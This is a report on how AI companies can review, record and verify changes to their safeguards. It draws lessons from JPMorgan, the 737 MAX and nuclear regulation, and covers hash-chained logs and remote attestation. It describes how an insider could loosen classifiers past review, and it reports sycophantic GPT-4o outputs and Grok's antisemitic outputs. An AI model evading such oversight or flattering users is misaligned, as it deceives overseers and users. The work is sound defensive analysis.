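
In 12 of the 40 cases, Opus 4.7 reported no problem without opening any files. These failures were concentrated among small changes, such as one-line parameter edits and changes to configuration files. Raising a threshold from 0.5 to 0.7 is a change of this kind. When the models had to search the existing code for a partly different set of 49 vulnerabilities, they looked at about twice as much material and did better, with initial rates ranging from 37% to 71%. A company could therefore have an AI reviewer regularly examine its whole live configuration as well as each proposed edit.

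The results come from one company, and the models had instructions not to report theoretical problems in new changes. The researchers didn't measure false alarms. All three models are older than the ones Anthropic and OpenAI now offer, so rates for current models may well be higher.

A person working with an AI reviewer doesn't necessarily catch more flaws than a person working alone. Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, had 29 developers review short programs with planted flaws, some starting from a review by ChatGPT. Both the aided and the unaided reviewers found a median of 50% of the flaws. ChatGPT's reviews had pointed out 42% on average, but the developers concentrated on the lines it had commented on and found few of the other flaws. They didn't save time either. The version of ChatGPT is long out of date, and when the researchers supplied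 a review that identified every planted flaw, the developers usually kept all of them. A better AI reviewer should therefore help, but it will still draw people's attention to the lines it comments on.

A requester's evidence can direct a reviewer's attention in the same way. A reviewer who starts with the manager's attachments will probably think about vaccine researchers and blocked questions. Tufano and colleagues recommend showing people the automated review only after they have done their own. Reviewers of safeguard changes could likewise see only the edit and write down what it might let through before they read the case for it.

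There is also some evidence that scrutiny declines with repetition. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied 11,429 reviews of code written by AI agents, made by 400 repeat reviewers in public software projects. Between the first and last tenth of their reviews, the approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, and the number of comments per review fell by 22%. Approval of human-written code in the same projects declined over roughly the same period, so reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general.

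The researchers favour habituation as an explanation, but they had no direct measure of code quality, so the agents may have earned the higher approval rate by writing better code. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026) offers some evidence against lax review. In its eye-tracking experiment, software engineers reviewed code labelled as AI-written just as thoroughly as other code, and looked at it for longer. The two findings are compatible, though, because the experiment couldn't show how people review after months of routine approvals.

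A change may be approved without a person examining it. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found that AI-generated code changes often received no review, and that AI agents did much of the reviewing that did happen, alone or alongside people. Organizations should record which approvals came from a person.

### What carries over to safeguard changes

The percentages from these experiments shouldn't be applied directly to an AI company. In both experiments by Braz and colleagues, volunteers recruited online reviewed unfamiliar code with nothing at stake. A safeguards engineer knows the system and would have to answer for a mistake, which should help them catch problems. But an engineer may also be reviewing a request from their own boss, or from someone whose goodwill they will need later, and no participant was in that position.

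The task also differs. A planted flaw is hidden among more than a hundred lines, while the manager's edit is a single number that any reviewer will notice. Reviewers can't tell from that number which requests will now get through, so they need measurements more than close reading. Reviewing a rewritten usage policy is more like reviewing the vacation program, where every line looks reasonable until the reviewer imagines a dishonest user.

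The benefit of instructing reviewers probably carries over, because it depends on what people pay attention to. Asking reviewers "Is this change reasonable?" leads them to assess the manager's argument, while asking "What could someone do after this change that they couldn't do before?" directs them to the lost protection. Asking the second question adds a few minutes to each review, which makes it the easiest improvement available.

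### Where the procedure fails by design

Separation of duties can exist only on paper. If the manager requesting a change supervises the reviewer, the record contains two names, but the reviewer's pay and promotion depend on the manager. Three approvals from the manager's department have the same weakness. To judge a review's independence, a board or auditor should count the approvers whose careers the manager can't affect.

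Letting the requester rate the risk creates a similar problem. The requester usually knows the change best, but they also benefit from a low rating because it brings less scrutiny. They can underrate a change in good faith, too. OpenAI did not proactively announce the sycophantic GPT-4o update because it expected the update to be fairly subtle, and it later concluded that there is no such thing as a small launch. A company can rely less on the requester's judgement by fixing the rating in advance for certain changes. For example, any edit that exempts an account, reduces monitoring or raises a blocking threshold could automatically count as high-risk.

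Companies need an emergency route for changes because a full review can finish too late to prevent damage. OpenAI's late-night edit to the system prompt is a legitimate example. But an insider could also call a blocked customer an emergency, loosen the classifier and let everyone forget the change. According to Open Security Architecture's *CM-03 Configuration Change Control*, older NIST guidance includes emergency changes in the change control process, so companies must still record and examine them.

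Splitting a change into steps can also defeat review, though it gives reviewers more chances to object. Suppose a reviewer would object to one large loosening 60% of the time. If the insider divides it into four steps and the reviewer has an independent 10% chance of objecting to each, the chance of at least one objection falls to 34%. At 20% per step, it is 59%, almost the same as for the single change. Splitting therefore helps the insider only when each step looks much less objectionable than the whole, as it does when reviewers compare each version with the last one instead of a fixed baseline. If the reviewer objects only to the fourth step, the first three remain in force unless somebody reopens them.

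When Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri assembled their test cases, they left out vulnerabilities that came from a sequence of changes, such as one that added dangerous code in a switched-off state and another that switched it on. They excluded these because neither change was sufficient alone. This was sensible for a clean experiment, but their detection rates don't cover vulnerabilities split across several changes.

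Even a good reviewer will probably object mostly to legitimate changes, because most changes that loosen safeguards are legitimate. If staff propose 200 such changes a year and two are harmful, a reviewer who objects to 60% of the harmful changes and 10% of the others will raise about 21 objections. On average, only 1.2 of them will concern a harmful change. Colleagues will tell the reviewer, usually correctly, that the objection was mistaken. The reviewer may well start approving more changes, as the reviewers in the study by Yu and colleagues did. It helps if an objection leads to another test rather than a refusal, since a mistaken objection then delays the requester by only a few hours.

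### Remedies and what they cost in time

A company could require more approvals to loosen a safeguard than to tighten it. One engineer and one reviewer might be enough to lower a blocking threshold so that more is blocked, while raising it would also need approval from someone outside the product team. Extra approvals would add less delay if the reviewers worked at the same time. Experienced reviewers in the study by Yu and colleagues submitted their reviews a median of 13.5 hours after the request, so two such reviews in sequence would take a little over a day. Two at once would take only as long as the slower one.

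It isn't always obvious whether a change strengthens or weakens a safeguard. Anthropic's redefined weapons threshold was tighter in one respect and looser in another, and a retrained classifier may block more requests of one kind and fewer of another. A company could treat a change as a loosening if it lets through more requests in any important category, but this strict rule would send many real improvements through the slower review.

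Another drawback is that if safeguards are easy to tighten and hard to loosen, false positives accumulate until customers or executives press for one large correction. Tightening can also do harm by blocking medical research or a soldier's legitimate request, so the company should still review it, and should answer requests to loosen within a set time. Restoring the previous version after a bad loosening should be the fastest change to make.

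Running a fixed test suite before and after each change gives the reviewer evidence that the requester did not select, but a small suite can miss a weakened safeguard. In the earlier model, the first halving of the false positive rate raised misses by 3 percentage points. With that increase, a suite of 200 harmful requests would contain, on average, six that got through only after the change. A suite of 20 would more likely than not contain none.

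For a simple threshold edit, this takes minutes because staff can reuse the scores from the previous run. A retrained classifier has to score everything again, and a serious attempt by human attackers can take days, as Trajectory Labs' work on Fable 5.1 did. A sensible compromise is to run the automated suite every time and use human attackers only for changes rated high-risk.

Someone other than the person requesting the change should own the test suite, or an insider could remove the test requests that would expose the change. A suite also can't detect harms it doesn't cover, as OpenAI discovered with sycophancy. The company has since promised to add sycophancy tests and to block launches on experts' judgement even when the metrics look good. Relying on judgement will sometimes delay a harmless update because of a hunch, but it gives testers with doubts some power to stop a launch, which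 the testers of the GPT-4o update lacked.

Emergency changes that loosen a safeguard should expire automatically. With a 72-hour limit, for example, the engineer can act at once, but the old setting returns unless somebody completes an ordinary review in that time. That may bring back the customer's original problem on a weekend, and staff will be tempted to renew the change without thinking. Renewing an emergency change should therefore require a different approver, as should renewing an exemption. An emergency change that tightens a safeguard should stay in place until somebody reviews it, because automatic expiry could expose the system to a newly discovered attack again.

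Yu and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers and having a second person inspect long runs of approvals. Both would make it harder for an insider to rely on one compliant colleague. Rotation slows reviews while each newcomer learns the system. The inspections can happen after release, so they add work but no delay.

The remaining remedy is to appoint reviewers whom the requester cannot remove. A reviewer from another department is enough for most requests, but not for those from the chief executive, to whom every department ultimately reports. Only the board has authority over the chief executive, so the board or one of its committees would have to appoint the reviewers for those requests, set their pay and approve any dismissal.

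Reviewers that far from the product need longer to understand a change, perhaps several days where a teammate needs an hour, so a small group will soon have a backlog. The company should send them only the changes that remove the most protection. The reviewers could also be wrong or obstructive, so the chief executive needs a way to appeal to the board. An appeal might take days or weeks, but the chief executive would have to give the directors a written reason for overruling the reviewer, and the directors could refuse.

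The arrangement works only if the release software rejects any change that lacks the independent approval, no matter who requests the change. Changes to the list of approvers and to the release software's settings need the same approval, or an executive could have staff weaken the review first and then the classifier.

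## What do banking, aviation and nuclear power show about approved changes to safeguards?

A reviewer whom the requester can't remove still has to recognize when a change weakens a safeguard. Companies in older industries face the same problem, and official investigators have documented some of their worst mistakes. In 2012 the bank JPMorgan Chase approved a new way of measuring risk that halved the measured risk of one of its units overnight. Boeing made a flight-control function on the 737 MAX about four times as powerful as an early safety analysis had assumed. In the US nuclear industry, federal rules specify which changes operators may approve alone.

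### JPMorgan's new measure of risk

JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office invested the bank's spare deposits. By early 2012 it had built a huge position in credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on how likely companies are to repay their debts. The bank set a $95 million limit on the unit's value at risk (VaR), an estimate of the loss that a portfolio should exceed only rarely, in this case on one trading day in twenty.

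In January 2012, JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office exceeded its limit on value-at-risk (VaR), an estimate of potential trading losses. The unit adopted a new VaR model instead of selling part of its position to reduce the risk. The new model cut the estimate from $132 million to $66 million, according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013). This took the unit from 39% over its limit to 31% under it with the same holdings, and traders used the extra room to take on more risk.

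Analysts at the bank had concluded that the old model overstated risk. The manager in the invented case said much the same about the classifier, and such complaints are sometimes right. But Naked Capitalism's *Senate "Whale" Report Reveals JP Morgan as a Lying, Scheming Rogue Trader* (2013) quotes a passage of the Senate report that describes a suspicious pattern. Traders, risk staff and analysts frequently attacked the accuracy of risk measures and proposed changes that would lower the measured risk. When the unit broke a limit, the bank mostly ignored the breach or raised the limit.

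The bank's model review group approved the new model although it had untested components and relied on staff to upload data by hand, according to the Senate findings recounted in Insider Monkey's *JPMorgan Chase & Co. (JPM)*. JPMorgan's own task force reported in January 2013 that a spreadsheet divided by the sum of two rates instead of their average, as the modeller had intended. The sum is twice the average, so the error halved the result and probably made prices look half as volatile as they were. The task force couldn't determine exactly how much the error had lowered the VaR, but it blamed a series of operational errors in the model for masking losses, according to GlobalCapital's *VaR Model Errors Masked Derivatives Losses, Says JPMorgan*.

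The unit eventually lost at least $6.2 billion. The size of that loss doesn't prove the new model wrong by itself, because the loss built up over months and VaR covers a single day. The spreadsheet error and the bank's decision to abandon the model in May are better evidence.

Bank staff expected the fall in VaR and saw it as a way to end the breach, when it should have prompted a closer look at the model. The task force found that the unit had failed to escalate its problems to senior management and the board, and that chief executive Jamie Dimon "could have better tested his reliance on what he was told", the publication CFO reported.

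The bank's main regulator had information that it didn't use, and the Senate subcommittee faulted it for failing to investigate the unit's repeated breaches of its limits. Investors had less information. In April the bank reported that the unit's VaR had averaged $67 million in the first quarter. In May it returned to the old model and corrected the figure to $129 million.

The chief financial officer later told the Securities and Exchange Commission that the bank hadn't been obliged to disclose the January change before May. The bank had reversed the change by the time it filed its quarterly report, so in its view there was no model change to disclose, according to an article republished by Better Markets. If that reading of the law is right, a company can loosen a risk measure and restore it between two reports without having to disclose either change.

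### Boeing's expanded flight-control function

The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) was software that could push the 737 MAX's nose down by moving the horizontal stabilizer, a surface on the tail. Boeing added it to make the aircraft handle like older 737s. In the early design, MCAS acted only in unusual high-speed manoeuvres and moved the stabilizer by at most 0.6 degrees at a time. After flight tests in 2016, Boeing extended it to low speeds, where the stabilizer has to move further to have the same effect, and raised the maximum to 2.5 degrees. The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* describes these changes.

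The larger movement helped the engineers solve a real handling problem. But the early safety analysis had assumed the smaller movement, and a false activation was now more dangerous and easier to trigger. The original version activated only when both the angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air) and the g-force were high. At low speed, the new version needed only a high angle of attack, which it read from a single sensor.

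The FAA's *Preliminary Summary* of its 737 MAX review lists MCAS's reliance on one sensor and its ability to reset and repeat its command as separate safety issues. A faulty sensor could therefore cause MCAS to move the stabilizer by much more than 2.5 degrees in total. In October 2018 and March 2019, two aircraft crashed after false readings activated MCAS, killing 346 people.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, had authorized some Boeing employees to approve parts of the 737 MAX design on its behalf. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), the report of an international panel, found signs that Boeing had put "undue pressures" on some of these employees. The panel also found that the FAA had assigned too few specialists to the design, as Insurance Journal (2019) reported. The Boeing employees were like a reviewer whose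 boss has requested the change, except that they also held the regulator's authority.

Boeing hadn't adequately briefed regulators about MCAS, according to Roll Call's *Probe faults Boeing over 737 Max details given to FAA before certification* (2019). The Transportation Department's inspector general found in 2020 that FAA flight-test staff knew about MCAS's larger movement, but that key certification engineers and the officials who decided how much training pilots needed did not. It would therefore have been true to say that the regulator knew about Boeing's change, even though the people who most needed the information didn't have it.

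Nobody evaluated MCAS as a complete, integrated function during certification, according to AVweb's *Review Panel*. AI safeguards that several teams change separately need to be tested together to avoid the same gap.

The House report blames engineers' faulty assumptions, management's lack of transparency and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA". The committee's majority staff wrote it, according to the House Transportation Committee's *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020). The international panel, which included regulators from Australia, Brazil, Canada, China and Europe, made similar criticisms, which suggests that the report's findings weren't merely partisan. The panel recommended improving the certification system rather than replacing it, so it didn't conclude that a company can never review its own work.

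### How nuclear operators judge their own changes

Before changing a nuclear plant, the operator must decide whether the change needs permission from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). For security plans, federal regulation 10 CFR 50.54(p) requires prior approval for any change that would decrease the plan's effectiveness. The operator can make other changes without approval, but must report them within two months and keep records of them for three years. The NRC has a parallel rule with the same deadlines for sites that store spent fuel.

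In an older letter to operators, the NRC explained that the test is whether the plan's overall effectiveness decreases. An operator could therefore remove a guard post without permission if a new barrier and camera made up for it. This test is sensible, because a rule against weakening any single measure would prevent many improvements. But it leaves the operator to judge whether the new measures make up for the one removed. The NRC acknowledged in the letter that operators had applied the rule inconsistently. In 2022, it proposed definitions of "change" and "decrease in safeguards effectiveness" as part of a wider rule, which its commissioners were still considering in June 2026.

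Safety changes come under 10 CFR 50.59, which has more detailed tests. The starting point is the plant's safety analysis report, a document that describes the plant and the accidents it can withstand. According to the eCFR's *Changes, tests, and experiments*, an operator needs a licence amendment before making a change that would do any of these things:

- cause more than a minimal increase in the frequency of an accident
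- cause more than a minimal increase in the likelihood that important safety equipment malfunctions
- cause more than a minimal increase in the consequences of an accident
- cause more than a minimal increase in the consequences of such a malfunction
- create the possibility of a new type of accident
- create the possibility of a malfunction with a new result
- exceed or alter a design limit for a barrier that contains radioactive material
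- depart from the method of evaluation used in the safety analysis

If none applies and the change doesn't affect the technical specifications in the licence, the operator can go ahead. It must record why it needed no amendment and, at least every 24 months, send the NRC a brief description of each change and a summary of the evaluation. It must keep records of changes to the plant for as long as the licence lasts. When another regulation has more specific criteria, as the one on security plans does, those criteria apply instead.

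If banks had worked under a rule similar to the last test, JPMorgan would have needed permission to use its new model, even if it sincerely believed the model was better. Without permission, an operator can alter part of an approved method only if the results are "conservative or essentially the same", and can switch to a different method only if the NRC has approved that method for the purpose. JPMorgan's new model cut the result by half, which is neither conservative nor essentially the same.

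The rule is weaker against a series of small changes. It doesn't define "minimal" numerically, and it compares each change with an updated safety analysis report that includes the operator's earlier changes. If an operator treats a 5% increase in accident frequency as minimal and makes ten such changes, the frequency rises by 63% in total. Reviewers of AI safeguards have the same problem if they compare each classifier with the previous version.

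Southern California Edison replaced the steam generators at its San Onofre nuclear plant in California after concluding that most of the redesign didn't need prior approval, a judgement that was later disputed. In January 2012 a tube in one of the new generators leaked, and the company permanently closed the plant the following year. The NRC's inspector general concluded in 2014 that inspectors had missed a chance in 2009 to identify shortcomings in the company's evaluation. A full licence review might not have found the design error either. But the company had written down its reasons, so investigators could later examine its judgement as well as the failed equipment.

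### Prior approval or a later report?

In all three industries, the company was the first to judge its own change. The cases differ much more in whom the company told and when.

| Change | Who first judged it | Who was told | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan's VaR model | The bank's staff and model review group | Managers, then investors | Managers beforehand, investors in May after the bank had dropped the model |
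| MCAS | Boeing, including staff with FAA authority | FAA flight testers, but not some key engineers and training officials | Flight testers before certification, some others only after the first crash |
| Nuclear security plan | The operator | The NRC | Beforehand if the operator sees a decrease, otherwise within two months |
| Nuclear safety change | The operator | The NRC | Beforehand if a test applies, otherwise at least every 24 months |

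Prior approval stops a harmful change before it does damage, but it also delays every harmless one. In the earlier example, a company makes 200 loosening changes a year, two of them harmful. Suppose a regulator needs 30 days to review each change and recognizes both harmful ones. Under prior approval, the 198 legitimate changes wait 30 days each, or 5,940 days in total. If the company can act first and report within 60 days, no change is delayed, but each harmful one stays in force for up to 90 days, for a total of up to 180 days.

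Prior approval then prevents more damage than it causes if a day with a harmful change in force does more than 33 times as much damage as a day's delay to a legitimate one. If the company has 12 months to report, the two harmful changes can last a total of 790 days, and the threshold falls to 7.5 times. A longer reporting deadline therefore strengthens the case for prior approval.

The nuclear rules combine the two designs. Suppose the tests pick out 20 of the 200 changes for prior approval, including both harmful ones. Only 18 legitimate changes then have to wait, which reduces the total delay from 5,940 days to 540. This result depends on the operator applying the tests correctly. An insider who wants a harmful change can classify it as harmless and report it later. The written evaluation provides some protection, as an entry in a register of exemptions does, but it helps less if the change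 does its damage before an inspector reads the evaluation.

### The NRC's own loosening

In 2026 the NRC began relaxing several of these checks under a presidential order to reduce unnecessary burdens. A security proposal (NRC, 2026) would give operators of spent-fuel stores 12 months, up from two, to report changes to their security plans. The agency argues that this is safe because the longer deadline would apply only to changes that don't decrease a plan's effectiveness. But the operator decides whether a change qualifies, and the report is how the NRC can find out that the operator was wrong.

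The same proposal would replace many detailed requirements for reactor security with broader performance criteria. The NRC would review new applicants' measures in advance, but would rely on inspections to check changes that existing plants make under the new criteria. Meanwhile, in April the commissioners approved an inspection programme that uses about half the previous resources, according to the NRC's *Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Security Inspection Program* (2026). They also retired eight inspection procedures, including one called "Security Plan Changes", though two new procedures cover the parts that matter most for risk, according to Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026).

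The commissioners also changed the mock attacks that test a plant's guards. Operators will lead these exercises by 2028, while the NRC observes and still picks the target. The agency will stop labelling the results "effective" or "ineffective". Jeremy Groom, a senior NRC official, said the labels had encouraged a win-or-lose mentality and that both sides learn more without them. He may be right, but without the labels it will be harder to tell whether a plant did worse after changing its security plan.

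A separate proposal from July would loosen the tests for safety changes. Operators could use probabilistic risk assessments, which estimate how often accidents would happen, to show that an increase in risk was minimal. They could also change some methods of analysis without permission if they followed an NRC-approved programme for validating models, according to POWER's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*. The NRC points out that operators may currently need a licence amendment just to use a more accurate tool. Under the proposal, it would mostly review the validation process and leave individual models to the operator. JPMorgan's validation process let through a model with a basic arithmetic error, so the NRC would still need to check how well operators carried out theirs.

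The Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026) argues that the security proposal would let owners dramatically weaken their protection against terrorists to save money. The NRC estimates net savings of $561 million to $1.01 billion over 30 years and maintains that plants would remain adequately protected. On October 22 the agency finalized a different rule, its first major change to reactor regulations under the order, according to *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026). Both proposals were therefore still pending then.

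The NRC made these proposals in public. It published the security proposal with an unofficial copy that marked the edits, and it gave people a month to comment. Anthropic did neither when it rewrote its safety framework in February.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

A nuclear operator may run the same reactor for decades, so a summary every 24 months usually describes equipment that is still there. Anthropic, by contrast, retuned Claude Fable's safeguards several times in the five months after its launch. A report two years later would mostly describe settings the company had long since replaced, on models it might no longer offer. An AI regulator would need to hear about important changes within days, probably through an automatic feed.

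The NRC also stations inspectors at every operating plant, and it can refuse to amend a licence. AI companies in the United States have no operating licence to amend, though some laws now require them to disclose certain changes. No regulator holds a detailed description of their live configuration. Without something like the safety analysis report, outsiders have no agreed baseline for deciding what counts as a change.

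Measurement is a harder problem. Engineers can use long experience to estimate how often a pump fails, but a classifier's miss rate can rise without any edit to the classifier as attackers find new wordings. The measured rate also depends on which test requests the company chooses. Nuclear security is closer to AI because guards also face opponents who adapt, and in that field the NRC still hasn't settled on what counts as a decrease in effectiveness.

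Banking may be the best guide of the three. JPMorgan's positions changed daily, its measure of risk was open to dispute, and the people constrained by that measure could plausibly argue that it was too strict. AI companies could adopt a version of the nuclear rule on methods without waiting for better measures. To replace a safeguard test, a company would run the old and new tests on the same model with the same settings. If the new test made the safeguards look better, someone outside the team would have to approve the switch, and the company would report both results until then.

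## Can version control and tamper-evident logs expose a rewrite?

Investigators could reconstruct JPMorgan's short-lived change to its risk model because the bank had kept records. AI companies change their safeguards much more often, so anyone who checks them later depends heavily on records that nobody has secretly edited. Version control and tamper-evident logs can provide such records cheaply and are good at exposing attempts to alter them. On their own, they can't show that a company's systems follow its published rules.

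### What a version history records

A version control system stores every version of a file, together with who saved it, when, and for what stated reason. Suppose the manager in the invented case leaves the threshold at 0.5 and exempts one pharmaceutical customer. The system would display the change like this, with a plus sign in front of each new line:

```
Author:  Product manager, life sciences
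Date:    Tue 6 Oct 2026, 16:42
Reason:  Fix false positives for vaccine customer

  biology_classifier:
    threshold: 0.5
+   exempt_accounts:
+     - 4471
```

A reviewer can quickly see from the two lines that one account now skips the classifier. A board member can find the same lines three years later, even if somebody has since removed the exemption. But the system stores whatever reason the manager typed, true or false, and the lines don't show who owns account 4471. If the company kept its exemptions in an ordinary customer database, it might have no such record of the change.

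In Git, the most widely used version control system, the author and date are also just text that the person saving the file supplies. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) made harmless use of this in April. He had an AI coding tool split Anthropic's long page of published system prompts into files with fake dates, which made the changes between models easy to browse. An administrator can also replace a project's whole history with an edited one. A company can set its servers to forbid this, but somebody at the company controls that setting too.

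### Hash chains and Merkle trees

A tamper-evident log makes such edits visible by using a hash function, which turns any text into a short fingerprint, typically 256 bits long. Changing one character of the text produces a completely different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same one. In a hash chain, each entry's fingerprint also covers the fingerprint before it:

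F₁ = H(entry 1)

Fₙ = H(Fₙ₋₁, entry n)

If an insider alters entry 400 in a log of 1,000, the 601 fingerprints from F₄₀₀ to F₁₀₀₀ change. Git links its versions in much the same way. But an insider who controls the log can recompute those fingerprints in less than a second, and the new chain will be consistent. Only someone who holds an old fingerprint that the insider can't alter can detect the change. If the company sends its latest fingerprint to an auditor every evening, the insider can still rewrite entries added since the last one was sent, but the auditor can detect changes to earlier entries.

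Chains are slow to check because an auditor may have to recompute most of a million-entry chain to confirm that one entry belongs to it. A Merkle tree avoids this. The log's software fingerprints every entry, combines the fingerprints in pairs, and fingerprints each pair. It repeats the pairing until only one fingerprint remains, called the root. To prove that an entry belongs to the log, the operator supplies the neighbouring fingerprint at each level. The auditor combines these with the entry's own fingerprint, level by level, and checks that the result matches the root.

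A tree of a million entries has 20 levels, because 2²⁰ is 1,048,576, so the proof consists of about 20 fingerprints. At 32 bytes each, they take up about 640 bytes, and doubling the size of the log adds one more fingerprint. *Right to History* (2026), which proposes a log of AI agents' actions, cites an earlier design by Crosby and Wallach that has a 3-kilobyte proof for 80 million events.

### Certificate Transparency

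The best working model is Certificate Transparency, which now covers billions of website certificates. A certificate lets a browser confirm that it has reached the real site. Many organizations can issue certificates, and a careless or corrupt one can issue a certificate for somebody else's site. Issuers therefore submit certificates to public logs built as Merkle trees, and major browsers reject a certificate that comes without a log operator's signed promise to include it.

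Independent monitors download the new entries and look for suspicious ones. This doesn't prevent a certificate from being issued by mistake, but it makes the mistake hard to hide. In September 2015, Google discovered through the logs that Symantec had issued a certificate for google.com without Google's permission.

A dishonest operator could try to get around the monitors by showing them a clean log and giving a victim's browser a proof from a second one. Each log would pass every check on its own. Consistency proofs make this harder by showing that a later version of a log extends an earlier one without changing or removing anything. Once the operator has shown someone the clean log, it can't switch that person to the other. Observers can also compare the roots, or fingerprints, of the logs they have seen. An AI company's board and its auditor, for example, could exchange one fingerprint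 a day. If the fingerprints differed for logs of the same length, they would know they had seen different lists of changes.

Monitoring would be harder for AI safeguards than for certificates. Google could recognize the bad certificate because it had Google's name on it and Google hadn't requested it. The log entry for an exemption wouldn't name the people it endangers, so they would have no reason to think that account 4471 concerns them. Somebody would have to be responsible for reading the log on their behalf.

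### Grok's public prompts

After somebody changed Grok's prompt without authorization in May 2025, xAI began publishing the prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code. In a statement reprinted by VentureBeat, the company promised that the public could review every prompt change and give feedback. *Make The Prompt Public*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, welcomed the move. It argued that the prompt is the easiest place for a rogue employee to bias a model, and that nobody could do this in a public prompt without everyone knowing.

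Over the July 4 weekend, xAI added instructions telling Grok to assume that media viewpoints are biased and to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) lists a July 7 Verge article about the edit. On July 8, Grok praised Hitler, made antisemitic remarks about Jewish surnames and embraced the name "MechaHitler". Outsiders had therefore read and publicized the edit before the worst outputs appeared, but they could not reverse it.

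xAI gave a different cause. According to its statement in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7 an update to other code in the system had brought back outdated instructions, which stayed live for 16 hours. xAI experimented with the instructions and blamed three of them. One told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", and the others told it to match a post's tone and to reply like a human. Unlike in May, the company didn't call the change unauthorized.

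Willison pointed out in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that the first of those lines wasn't in the history of Grok's published prompts. There may be an innocent reason, since the repository was less than two months old and the line could have been older. But if xAI's account is right, Grok spent 16 hours following instructions that nobody could have found by reading the repository. Outsiders also couldn't repeat xAI's experiments to learn how much the published edit had contributed. After the May incident, AI Futures Project had mentioned that some people suspected the offending instruction had entered through a peripheral tool, in which case publishing the prompt would not have exposed it.

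Willison concluded that xAI was updating the repository by hand and advised the company to update it automatically whenever a new prompt went live. The published history still let Willison (2025) follow a series of edits in mid-July. These told Grok to give its own reasoned view instead of adopting Elon Musk's or xAI's, and to avoid searching the web for facts about its own identity. The history also showed that xAI later added "even when asked" to the second instruction.

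The repository may since have fallen behind. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which collected evidence until June 3, lists prompts for Grok 3, Grok 4, the Grok bot on X and a feature that explains posts, along with text that xAI adds to requests from software developers. It gives the repository's last update as December 2025. xAI may have left its prompts unchanged for about half a year, or it may have changed them without publishing the changes. Because xAI updates the repository by hand, outsiders can't tell from the repository alone which happened.

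### What OpenAI and Anthropic publish

In May 2024, OpenAI released the first version of its Model Spec, a document that sets out how it intends its models to behave. It keeps dated versions online, so anyone can compare them. But the Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta disclosed no system prompts for their deployed models.

A specification's history records changes in what a company intends, which can differ from changes in what its models do. When OpenAI launched the flattering version of GPT-4o in April 2025, its Model Spec already included an instruction not to be sycophantic, so someone watching the document for changes that month would have had no warning.

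Anthropic publishes both kinds of text. The Institute counted 25 updates to the prompts of 13 Claude models, and Anthropic has committed to logging changes. The published prompts cover its website and mobile apps. They omit the descriptions of Claude's tools and don't apply to the API that business customers use, so an exempt business customer may never encounter a published prompt.

The published version of Claude's constitution, Anthropic's equivalent of the Model Spec, lagged for a time behind the one in use. Anthropic released a version with 58 principles in May 2023 and a very different one in January 2026. In between, outsiders extracted a document of about 14,000 tokens (units of text roughly the length of a short word) from Claude Opus 4.5, and Anthropic confirmed that it was authentic and had been part of the model's training. Nothing suggests that Anthropic was hiding a weakened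 safeguard.

Chan warns in *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* that without evidence that models follow their specifications, a developer could respond to public criticism by changing only the specification. An insider would find it more useful to change the model while leaving the specification as it was.

AI Futures Project argues that companies rarely lie outright, because regulators, investors and journalists punish lies more harshly than silence. It would also protect whistleblowers, since a company would need staff to carry out a secret second specification. This is a reasonable defence against a long-running deception involving a whole team, but it is much weaker against a single edit that one manager makes and one colleague approves, because neither has published anything false.

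### Linking the text to the running system

Remote attestation is a technical way to check whether a company runs what it publishes. The server loads its software into a trusted execution environment, an area of a chip that even the machine's operating system can't read or modify. As the software loads, the hardware computes a fingerprint of it, called a measurement, then signs a report containing the measurement with a key that the manufacturer vouches for. An outsider checks the signature and compares the measurement with the expected one. Chan suggests that developers could use this method to let outsiders confirm that the prompt in use matches the published one, although it might slow the system down.

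Jin, Duan and colleagues built a small version for AI agents, described in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026). A developer runs a public safety filter inside the protected area, and each answer comes with a signed report showing that the filter ran. The researchers tried altering the filter's code 10 times, the report 100 times and the answer 100 times, and the checks caught every attempt. The protected area made the filter and the agent 25% to 38% slower, and producing the report added about a tenth of a second. Their server cost about 19 cents an hour, 18.5 times as much as an ordinary one, though a company that already runs large servers would probably see a smaller difference.

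Llama Guard 3, one of the filters Jin and colleagues used, found only 54% of the unsafe content in their test, yet a user would have received valid proof that the filter had run. They therefore warn against treating their system as proof of safety. The filter's model also ran on an outside service, so the report covered the code that called the model but not the model itself.

The measurement can reveal changes only to what it covers. Jin and colleagues include the filter and its configuration, but they load the developer's own agent afterwards so that it can stay private. An edit to the agent's prompt would therefore leave the measurement unchanged. If an AI company's software fetched its exemption list from a database after starting up, adding accounts to the list would not change the measurement either. To expose such changes, the company would have to include a fingerprint of the list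 in each signed report and update it whenever the list changed.

Apple has used attestation in an AI service since 2024, though to protect privacy rather than to prevent misuse. *Private Cloud Compute* introduces a system for handling requests that are too demanding for a phone. Willison (2024) noted that it addresses the risk that a future code change could undo today's promise. Apple said it would publish the software for every version it ran and record it in a tamper-evident log, and that its devices would send data only to servers that could prove they were running publicly listed software. Even an Apple employee with every internal approval would have to publish a weakened version for outsiders to examine before devices would send data to it.

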